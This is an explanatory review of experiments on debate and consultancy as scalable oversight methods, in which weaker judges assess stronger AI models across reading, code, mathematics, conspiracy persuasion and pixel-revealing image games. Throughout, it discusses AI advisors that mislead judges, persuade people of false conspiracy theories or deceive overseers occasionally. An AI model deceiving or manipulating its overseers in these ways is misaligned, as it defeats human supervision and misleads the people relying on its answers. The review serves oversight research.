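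Choosing from four drafts seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. A developer who could see only win rates would have counted the higher rating as progress. This method, called best-of-N, is meant to substitute for training while using less compute, so Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

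Another team got similar results in 2024 with GSM8K alone. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs and paired them with the correct answers. Seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several small Llama models, served as debaters in single-turn debates. The four judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat an unaided judge. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

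The ratings seem to have been a poor measure of skill in this experiment. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, and GPT-4o as judge ranked itself fifth. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the Llama 2 7B judge preferred Llama 2 13B. If judges reward a familiar style of writing, we have little reason to expect high ratings to go with accurate verdicts. The design also limits what we can conclude from the missing trend, because some pairings matched a weak debater with a stronger judge, and debaters had only one turn, so they could not answer each other's arguments.

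In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues and studied how results change with the general capability of the judge and the debaters. On TruthfulQA, the debaters' performance stayed flat as their capability rose, as expected in a contest between opponents, while the judge's performance rose with its own capability. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a capable judge could resist very persuasive debaters. But a more capable judge would probably also answer more of the questions correctly without a debate. Engels and colleagues also compared debate with three other oversight games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate when the system under oversight was a fixed number of Elo points stronger than its overseer, but success rates in all four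 games fell as that system grew stronger. The debate experiments assume that both debaters really try to defeat each other.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used much newer models and changed the format. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem. A critic reads it, decides whether it agrees, and explains why. They then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model accepts or rejects the solution. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an earlier account of the same work, compares a proposer working without a critic to an expert whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a layperson. Such an expert does best by being persuasive, and persuasiveness is a weaker sign of quality when the layperson can check less.

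The main comparison was with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. This is a more demanding baseline than assigned consultancy because nobody has to defend an assigned false answer. In two shorter versions, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

The original study used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out the rule that turns one grid into another and applies it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In June 2026, the researchers added competition mathematics, with between 721 and 745 problems per pairing. These are the macro-F1 scores for the judges' verdicts:

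| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
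| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings. The logic results are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. For the two Claude models, for instance, the 95% interval runs from 6 to 26 points. In the other two pairings, debate made no detectable difference, and the experiment was probably large enough to detect a gain of three to five points.

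Where debate helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong solutions and by only 4 to 7 for correct ones. On a logic puzzle, the critic might point out where the proposed rule doesn't fit the grids, which the judge can check without solving the puzzle. Getting better at rejecting wrong solutions is more valuable for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for an error, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

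When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected many correct answers that it couldn't have found itself. Adding the critic's opening made it 33 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution, but also about 9 points more likely to accept a wrong one.

Debate's mathematics results look good compared with consultancy, but less so compared with a judge that only read the solution. In all three pairings, the judge scored lower after hearing the proposer defend its solution in consultancy than after only reading it. When the researchers manually reviewed transcripts from the less capable models, they found that consultants had persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. Debate recovered some or all of the lost points. The gpt-oss judge, for example, scored six points higher with debate than with consultancy, but almost exactly the same as with no speeches. Only the larger Qwen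 pairing did better with debate than with no speeches, by about five points.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain debate's advantage on code. The researchers gave judges two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own solution. The larger Qwen pairing didn't improve significantly, and the smaller one did six points worse.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims itself instead of just summarising them as testimony.

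Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at finding them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems scored 76% to 91% as checkers. But this wasn't enough for debate to succeed. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic, so the critic had nothing to add.

A further experiment supports the first condition. The researchers kept the larger Qwen pairing's programming debates and changed only the judge, replacing the 35B model with the 122B model that had written the arguments. They also tried a simpler judge prompt. Macro-F1 changed as follows:

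| What the judge saw | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

With the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3. This judge was better at assessing solutions on its own, so it needed the critic less.

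To make judges careful, the original prompt told them to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example themselves. But in some debates where the proposer and critic both rightly called a solution correct, the judge invented a counterexample, made an arithmetic mistake in it, and overruled them. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge did 8 points better in consultancy and only 1 point better in debate. About half of debate's original advantage in this pairing therefore came from instructions that lowered the consultancy baseline. Elasky and colleagues treat the remaining 7 points as the more robust estimate. They didn't rerun the logic puzzles with a simpler prompt, so debate's gains there could be inflated too.

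The evidence for the second condition comes from the judges' written explanations. In the three pairings where debate helped on code and logic, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 82% of consultancies but 31% of full debates, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in full debates. Once a critic had given an opinion, these judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of checking.

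But these rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often judges did their own checking before reaching a wrong one. A later analysis suggests that when the critic was wrong, judges often didn't check its claims, or couldn't check them well enough. The 35B Qwen judge's recall, one measure of how often it classifies solutions correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is due to harder problems, which mislead both models. Still, the researchers concluded that the judge was probably mostly accepting a better classifier's verdicts without properly checking them, which is in tension with the claim that successful judges verify what they are told.

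The flat scores in the last two rows of the table fit this interpretation. Wherever debate helped on code and logic, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A developer could have gotten nearly the same result by using the critic's opinion instead of the judge's, but that would be safe only if the critic could be trusted.

The study also can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held in three of the five pairings and both failed in the other two. The first condition is much easier to justify, since a judge can't gain by following a critic that is no better than itself. The proposer, critic and judge in every pairing also came from the same family of models. The researchers think such models probably share blind spots, and they planned to test pairings across families.

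### One critique did as well as a debate

In the pairings where debate helped on code and logic, the rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who read the full debate agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend the shorter procedure, without rebuttals, when the goal is only to label a solution as right or wrong. Rebuttals may still matter during training, which the researchers didn't test.

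Khan, Kenton and their colleagues found similar results, so this is unlikely to be specific to one format. Debate is supposed to work through an exchange that narrows the disagreement to a point the judge can settle. If judges do as well without the exchange, these experiments have shown that a second opinion helps, but not that narrowing the disagreement does.

The format may be partly to blame, since the speakers in these debates wrote whatever they liked, while the OpenAI team made its debaters pick one disputed claim in each round. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on unstructured debates. The tasks may matter too. A programming solution can fail on a single input, so one good counterexample can end the argument, whereas a research plan might need several rounds of objections and replies.

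### Is it a fair measure, and is it debate?

Julian Michael, first author of the New York University study with human debaters, raised two objections in an online discussion of Elasky and colleagues' results. The first was that macro-F1 favours evenly divided verdicts, which could give debate an advantage because consultancy makes judges agree with the proposer. He asked for the accuracy figures.

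The researchers accepted that this could happen and calculated how large the effect would be. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge accepted 79% of solutions after a debate and 86% after a consultancy. A judge guessing at random with the same acceptance rates would have a macro-F1 of 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so the bias accounts for about one of the 14 points.

They also gave the differences in accuracy, along with balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones. Guessing scores 50% on balanced accuracy no matter how many solutions the judge accepts. These are debate's gains over consultancy, in percentage points:

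| Task | Debater and judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | +5.8 |
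| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 |

The same five combinations of task and models show significant gains in both macro-F1 and plain accuracy, so the result isn't due to the choice of macro-F1. Some gains are smaller in accuracy, though. On code, the larger Qwen pairing improved by about 8 points in accuracy, compared with 14 in macro-F1, using the prompt that put consultancy at a disadvantage.

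Michael also objected that a critic free to agree isn't taking part in an adversarial debate. He thought the procedure sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding, and that research on supervising stronger systems needs to test opponents who are trying to win. The researchers agreed that their format is collaborative and said they wanted to test both collaborative and adversarial formats under training.

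This objection is harder to answer than the one about macro-F1. The experiment didn't reward the critic for misleading the judge, so good results depended on a critic that was both more capable than the judge and trying to get the answer right. Developers need debate most when they can't assume the critic has that aim. The judge performed worse when the critic was honestly mistaken, which suggests that a dishonest critic could do considerable damage.

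Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that competing in a debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge, which may conflict with helping the judge find the truth. They propose that the models work together to resolve their disagreements instead.

Developers who want to train models in a collaborative format still need a rule for rewarding them. Elasky and colleagues plan to reward the winner and penalise the loser when proposer and critic disagree, and to give neither a reward when they agree. If they agree on a wrong answer, both are penalised. That last rule is easy to apply to programming problems with hidden tests. On a question without an answer key, only the judge could decide that both models were wrong, and it would have no criticism to help it.

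## What a comparison with a single advisor shows

Much of the evidence for debate comes from comparing it with consultancy, so it matters what the consultant is supposed to represent and how often it is wrong.

Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a model earns reward by convincing the people who rate it. Kenton and colleagues describe assigned consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which raters can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that an everyday user who questions a single model before accepting its answer is also in the position of a consultancy judge.

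One of the researchers who had consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time explained why in a comment on *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), a post that argues for a different baseline. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 90% without supervising anything. A judge can't do this in a debate between two assigned answers. When the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge starts from 50% under both protocols, and any accuracy above that comes from the protocol. The researcher added that nobody should use consultancy this way to get answers in practice.

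### If the consultant were usually right

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right in 74% of human consultancies, and dishonest consultants misled them 40% of the time. If exactly half the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones:

½ × (0.88 + 0.60) = 0.74

Now suppose that consultants defended the correct answer 80% of the time and judges reacted to them exactly as before:

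0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.60 ≈ 0.82

That is close to the 84% that judges achieved after human debates. But the judges in this example score higher only because fewer of their consultants argue for the wrong answer, and they are no better at catching the ones who do.

The calculation is an illustration, and real judges would probably behave differently. If they knew the consultant was usually right, they would have less reason for suspicion and might accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. An experimenter assigns wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike, whereas a consultant that chooses its own answers mostly errs on hard questions, where the judge is also easier to mislead. With these figures, a consultant that is right more than about 83% of the time is more accurate than the judges assessing it, so it would be better to accept its answers without judging them.

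### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Fabien Roger argues that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy instead. His version includes training:

1. The consultant picks one of two answers and writes a justification.
2. The judge reads them and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.
3. The consultant receives this estimate as its reward.

After training, the developer takes whatever answer the consultant picks and no longer needs the judge.

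Roger argues that the reward limits how much an untrusted model can mislead the judge when it chooses which answer to defend. Let c_c be how convincing the consultant can make the correct answer, and c_i how convincing it can make the incorrect one. If c_c is greater than c_i, a consultant gets more reward for defending the correct answer, even if it would prefer to mislead. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance. Its one advantage is that it still gets half the questions right when c_c and c_i are equal, whereas an open consultant could then choose the wrong answer every time. But a developer who knew that the judge couldn't tell the difference could get the same accuracy by choosing answers at random.

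Roger also describes situations in which open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose the judge's reactions are mostly noise. Each time, c_c comes from a normal distribution with mean ε and c_i from one with mean −ε, and both have a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. A debate compares one draw of each, so the correct side wins with probability

Φ(√2 × ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, this is only 56%. A consultant that can't predict the noise does best, on average, by picking the correct answer every time. Open consultancy would then always be right.

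This example assumes that putting the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Roger calls the assumptions somewhat unrealistic, and this one rules out the main benefit debate is meant to provide. Another of his examples is more persuasive. If a question requires a long calculation whose result nobody can guess, an open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose its answer. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to show a calculation that may support the opponent.

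Roger estimated a 70% chance that a consultant trained this way would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on the QuALITY stories, and a 50% chance on GPQA, the set of very hard science questions.

In a reply, Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 study with hidden stories, disputed that truth is more convincing than falsehood when the judge hears only one side. Khan could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept either. In a debate, the judge would have to compare them and choose. If c_i is greater than c_c, open consultancy trains the model to give wrong answers. Roger accepted that debate would probably work better with very capable models, but thought that only experiments could show when and on which tasks its advantage starts to matter.

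The researcher who defended the even split thought open consultancy was a good baseline for "open" debate but not for the usual kind, because a model trained through debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win.

### Judges who follow a wrong choice

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison but did not train the models. They reused their existing consultancies, keeping those in which the consultant defended the answer it gave when asked directly. For open debate, they treated the debater defending that answer as the protagonist, while its opponent defended the other answer. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

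According to Kenton and colleagues, judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether or not the consultant had chosen the correct answer. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a correct one. The researchers plot how often judges followed a wrong choice but give no percentages in the text.

Open consultancy nevertheless produced higher overall accuracy than open debate on the questions with a hidden text. On the other questions, it was about as accurate as open debate for the strongest judge and more accurate for weaker ones. This is possible because correct choices were so common. When a model is right 84% of the time, a protocol that makes judges one percentage point worse on correct choices has to make them more than five points better on wrong choices to compensate. At 88%, the improvement has to be more than seven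 points.

The first published figures for open consultancy contained an error because the code used the judge's answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant would choose. After the correction, weak judges were roughly as accurate as the consultant answering alone, so they could have done about as well by accepting every answer the consultant chose.

This is a serious weakness for training, because the model would be rewarded for its mistakes. The results favour debate on this point, but they don't test Roger's main claim that rewarding the consultant for being convincing would teach it to choose correct answers. The consultant here chose its answers through ordinary question answering, before any judge had influenced its choices.

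### Planning for a dishonest advisor

Today's models usually choose the correct answer because earlier training has made them knowledgeable and fairly honest. High accuracy in open consultancy may therefore reflect the consultant's good behaviour more than the judge's ability to supervise it. A safety test has to show what would happen if the consultant tried to mislead the judge, and current models will mislead consistently only if an experimenter assigns them wrong answers.

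This is a good reason to keep assigned consultancy, but not to rely on its overall accuracy. A deceptive model needn't lie half the time, and if it lied on one question in fifty, a judge who believed everything would still be right 98% of the time. The rate at which judges accept a wrong answer is more useful, and it was 40% for Michael and colleagues' human consultants.

Open consultancy remains the better comparison for someone who wants the best available answers from a model. Roger agreed that assigned consultancy is useful for finding out what makes debate work. Elasky and colleagues later used an open consultant as their main baseline, and debate still beat it on some tasks.

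A judge with one advisor can also depend less on what that advisor chooses to show. In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement against fixed records. If the schedule breaks any of 20 requirements, each check has at least a 5% chance of finding a violation, no matter how persuasive the model is. The method works only if the claim can be broken down into such checks and the person carries them out correctly. Most questions in the debate experiments don't come with a list of checks.

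### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would look excellent by judge accuracy even though it involves no oversight.

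They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer when the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer when the model argues for that. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because its judge gives a probability of one to whichever answer the model argues for.

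The objection is decisive against accuracy figures from open consultancy, which depend on how often the consultant is right. It is weaker against assigned consultancy with an even split, where accuracy already depends only on how much more often judges accept correct answers than wrong ones. If a model earns one point whenever the judge accepts its answer, ranking protocols by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. In Michael and colleagues' study, using the estimate of 88% for honest consultants, that difference was 48 percentage points in consultancy (88 − 40) and 68 in debate (84 − 16).

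Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The debaters and consultants were two Claude 3.5 models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. For these results, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which give a scale from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Advantage for truth |
|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
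| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

For an unaided judge, and for debates in which both sides write at once, these scores convert directly into the average probability the judge assigned to the correct answer. On a small set of questions, that average was slightly higher after a debate (about 85%) than unaided (81%).

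The poor result for consultancy is more striking, because a judge who could question the model was much easier to mislead than one who only read its argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the interaction itself lets the model manipulate the judge. But only the consultants' prompt told the model that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct, and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The experiment can't separate the effect of this prompt from the effect of the questioning.

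The measure is also limited, like most of this research, because the dishonest model is an ordinary model instructed to argue for a falsehood. A model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently. The researchers suggest looking at the worst scores as well as the average, since a single successful deception could cause serious harm.

### One model arguing for and against conspiracy theories

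Roger's proposal depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, and one experiment gives some evidence on whether it is. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then had a text conversation with a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

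The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth used models that were among the most capable at the time. The figures are average changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
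| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, truth had no consistent advantage, although arguments against a theory more often changed people's minds by a very large amount. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

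This is a problem for a scheme that rewards a consultant for the judge's final confidence. In the first study, participants' average confidence that a theory was true started at about 55 and rose to just under 70 after the model argued for it. After the model argued against a theory, their average confidence that it was false was about 57. A consultant that always took the same side would therefore have received more reward for promoting conspiracy theories. Most of the gap between the two final figures comes from the participants' starting beliefs, since they had picked theories they found fairly plausible. Judges in a consultancy also know that the advisor may be lying, while these participants learnt of any deception only afterwards.

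Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds compared with the earlier studies. In about 15% of those conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and when it did, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model. Clearly false statements fell from 22.8% of its checkable claims to 5.9%, so its remaining persuasive effect came largely from true statements that gave a misleading impression, which verified quotations can also do.

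GPT-5.2 behaved much the same way without the instruction. When told to promote a theory, it mostly argued against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Such safeguards depend on the model's cooperation, though, which evaluators can't assume in a safety test.

Costello and colleagues also had a model correct the false claims immediately afterwards. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. A second speaker can evidently reverse the first speaker's effect on belief. But the experimenters had also told participants that the first model had misled them, whereas a debater would have to prove that the other speaker was misleading the judge.

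## Debates about images

A debater who accuses its opponent of misleading the judge needs evidence, and in a debate about an image, it can show the judge part of the image. The first debate experiment worked this way. Researchers have since run more debates about images, using better judges and models that can describe images.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran debates about images from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits on a black background. Both debaters see the whole picture, but the judge sees none of it at first. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single non-black pixels until the judge has seen four or six. The judge then picks the digit that fits those pixels better.

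The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 48.2% when it saw four. The researchers kept it fixed during the debates because training it on them would have required the correct answers, and debate is supposed to work without those.

They didn't train the debaters either. A program chose the moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing software. Before each move, it tried out 10,000 possible continuations, had the judge score the end of each one, and then revealed the pixel it had explored most. To spread its attention, the search gave each pixel a bonus of

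(1/m) × √N / (1 + n)

where m is the number of non-black pixels in the picture, N the number of continuations tried so far from that position, and n the number that began with that pixel. A neglected pixel has a small n and so a large bonus.

In an example game from Irving and colleagues, the picture shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6. The honest debater replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and wins.

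These are the percentages of pictures on which the honest debater won:

| Pixels | Who moves first | Liar can change its digit | Liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5 | 90.4 |

When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to an average of 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. Without the commitment, the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels fit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. Average accuracy was then only 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

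For each picture, the program played nine games with the committed liar, one for each wrong digit, and counted the liar as the winner if any of the nine lies worked. This makes the comparison with random pixels fairer than it first appears. Although the judge chooses between only two digits in each game, the correct digit has to beat all nine wrong ones, just as it does when the judge picks from ten. The honest debater's advantage is that it knows which lie to answer and can choose its pixels accordingly.

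Moving second also helped, especially against a liar who hadn't committed. The second player can use any winning plan available to the first by ignoring the opening move.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The easiest way to show that a digit isn't an 8 is to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, and the rules didn't allow that.

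Participants in an AI safety research camp later replicated the experiment and got comparable results with pictures of clothing. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík also showed how to use debate to train an image classifier. But the original experiment compared debate only with random pixels, not with a consultant choosing all the pixels alone, so it couldn't show what the opponent contributed.

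### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. The debaters talk to the judge in ordinary language and can draw rectangles to show where things are. Anything they say may be a lie, but each can reveal one genuine pixel per debate.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat, but Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says it's a blade of grass and the dog is playing on a lawn. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it.

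One pixel each is enough because the threat of revealing it is the main deterrent to lying. If Alice lies about a colour, Bob can use his pixel to expose her at once, so by keeping it he in effect admits that she told the truth. Someone who tried the game reported that most of the information came from the rectangles.

This game is much closer than the digit game to what debate is supposed to do, because the liar makes false statements and the honest debater has to break them down into something the judge can check. Staff at OpenAI found that the honest player tended to win. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how often the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly. A trained model might not have that difficulty. The games were informal, and Irving and colleagues did not publish the number of wins.

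### Players that choose at random from their best moves

In 2026, another team revisited the pixel game and added a consultant, which earlier work had lacked. They divided each picture into 36 square cells and showed the judge four of them. They used digits, clothing and small colour photographs, both in their original form and altered to remove the simplest statistical differences between classes.

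The consultant names a class, such as "7" or "shirt", and reveals the four cells that best support it. In the debate, the first agent also names a class, but its opponent chooses two of the four cells and tries to lower the judge's confidence in that class.

The researchers also studied imperfect players, using quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best. There are 58,905 ways to reveal four of 36 cells. A consultant that quantilizes at 1% chooses at random from the 589 or so sets most convincing to the judge, so no set is more than 100 times as likely to appear as it would be by chance. If only a handful of sets would fool the judge, the consultant will seldom choose one. A smaller fraction makes a stronger player, and at the extreme the player always makes the best move.

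The main measure was how often the agent named the correct class. At the weakest setting, the cells are completely random, and the agent just names the class that the judge would favour on average over all possible sets of cells. These are the results in per cent for a judge trained only on random cells:

| Pictures | Judge with one random set of cells | Average over all random sets | Consultant at full strength | Debate at full strength, four turns | Classifier that sees the whole picture |
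|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Digits, altered | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| Clothing | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| Photographs | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
| Photographs, altered | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

As the consultant became stronger, it named the correct class less often because it got better at finding unusual cells that made the judge confident in a wrong one. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly the same. At full strength, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy, a pattern similar to the one Khan and colleagues found with hidden stories.

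Debate looks less impressive beside the second column, which shows that averaging the weak judge's opinion over random cells did about as well. Even at its best setting, with two equally skilled debaters, debate beat this average by less than 3 points. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the first agent away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. The 2018 experiment compared debate with a single random set of pixels, which looks like a weak baseline given these results.

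An opponent stronger than the first agent made that agent slightly more likely to name the correct class, but it also made the revealed cells harder for the judge to interpret, so the judge classified them less accurately.

The researchers then trained new judges on the cells that each protocol produced and told them which class the first agent had named. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. On the original digits, the consultant named the correct class 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.4% to 94.1% for two-turn debates and 88% to 89% for four-turn debates. The researchers couldn't explain why longer debates did worse. The search covered only a small sample of the possible moves, so the players did not play perfectly.

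These judges had mostly learnt to accept the agent's claim, but to penalise the agent when the cells showed the claim was false. If that is enough to keep a consultant honest, adding an opponent helps little. But developers can train a judge this way only where they have the correct answers. Random evidence is also unusually informative in these pictures. Four random lines from a novel would seldom answer a question about its plot, so averaging over random evidence would probably work much less well than debate there. Quantilizing is an odd model of a weak player, since each agent chooses its own moves carelessly but predicts exactly how carelessly everyone else will play.

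### Choosing true evidence and refuting false claims

In the pixel games, a dishonest debater can name the wrong digit but can reveal only genuine pixels. It can support its claim only by choosing which pixels to show, and the honest debater can respond only by revealing others. These games therefore test whether an opponent can correct a one-sided choice of evidence. They are a much weaker test of whether a judge can follow a rebuttal of a false argument. In debates about hidden stories, verified quotes are also genuine evidence that debaters select, but the debaters can lie about what a quote means.

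The 2026 team added a very simple form of argument. With each cell, an agent could send the judge one bit, a 0 or a 1 with no fixed meaning, and the agents and judge could develop a use for it during training. The agents mostly used the bits to repeat which class they had named, and the judge's accuracy changed by about a point at most. The small effect may be due more to the one-bit limit than to arguments in general. The researchers point out that a judge with unlimited computing power wouldn't need arguments, because it could work out everything from the evidence. Arguments should help most when the judge has the facts but can't do the reasoning, and the pixel games don't test that case.

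### A judge that cannot see the picture

Language model debaters can describe a picture instead of revealing pieces of it, and their descriptions can be false. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of models that can process images argue before a judge that reads only text. The judge received the question, both models' descriptions of the picture and two rounds of argument, with no guarantee that the descriptions were accurate.

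The researchers first had four models answer questions from three sets: MME (yes-or-no questions about pictures), MathVista (mathematics with diagrams) and MMMU, which Kenton and colleagues also used. Two models debated only if they disagreed, and each defended its own answer rather than an assigned one. On multiple-choice questions, they could both be wrong, and the judge could reject both answers. The consultant in the comparison also defended its own answer.

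These are the accuracy rates, in per cent, on the questions where each model disagreed with another:

| Model | Model alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
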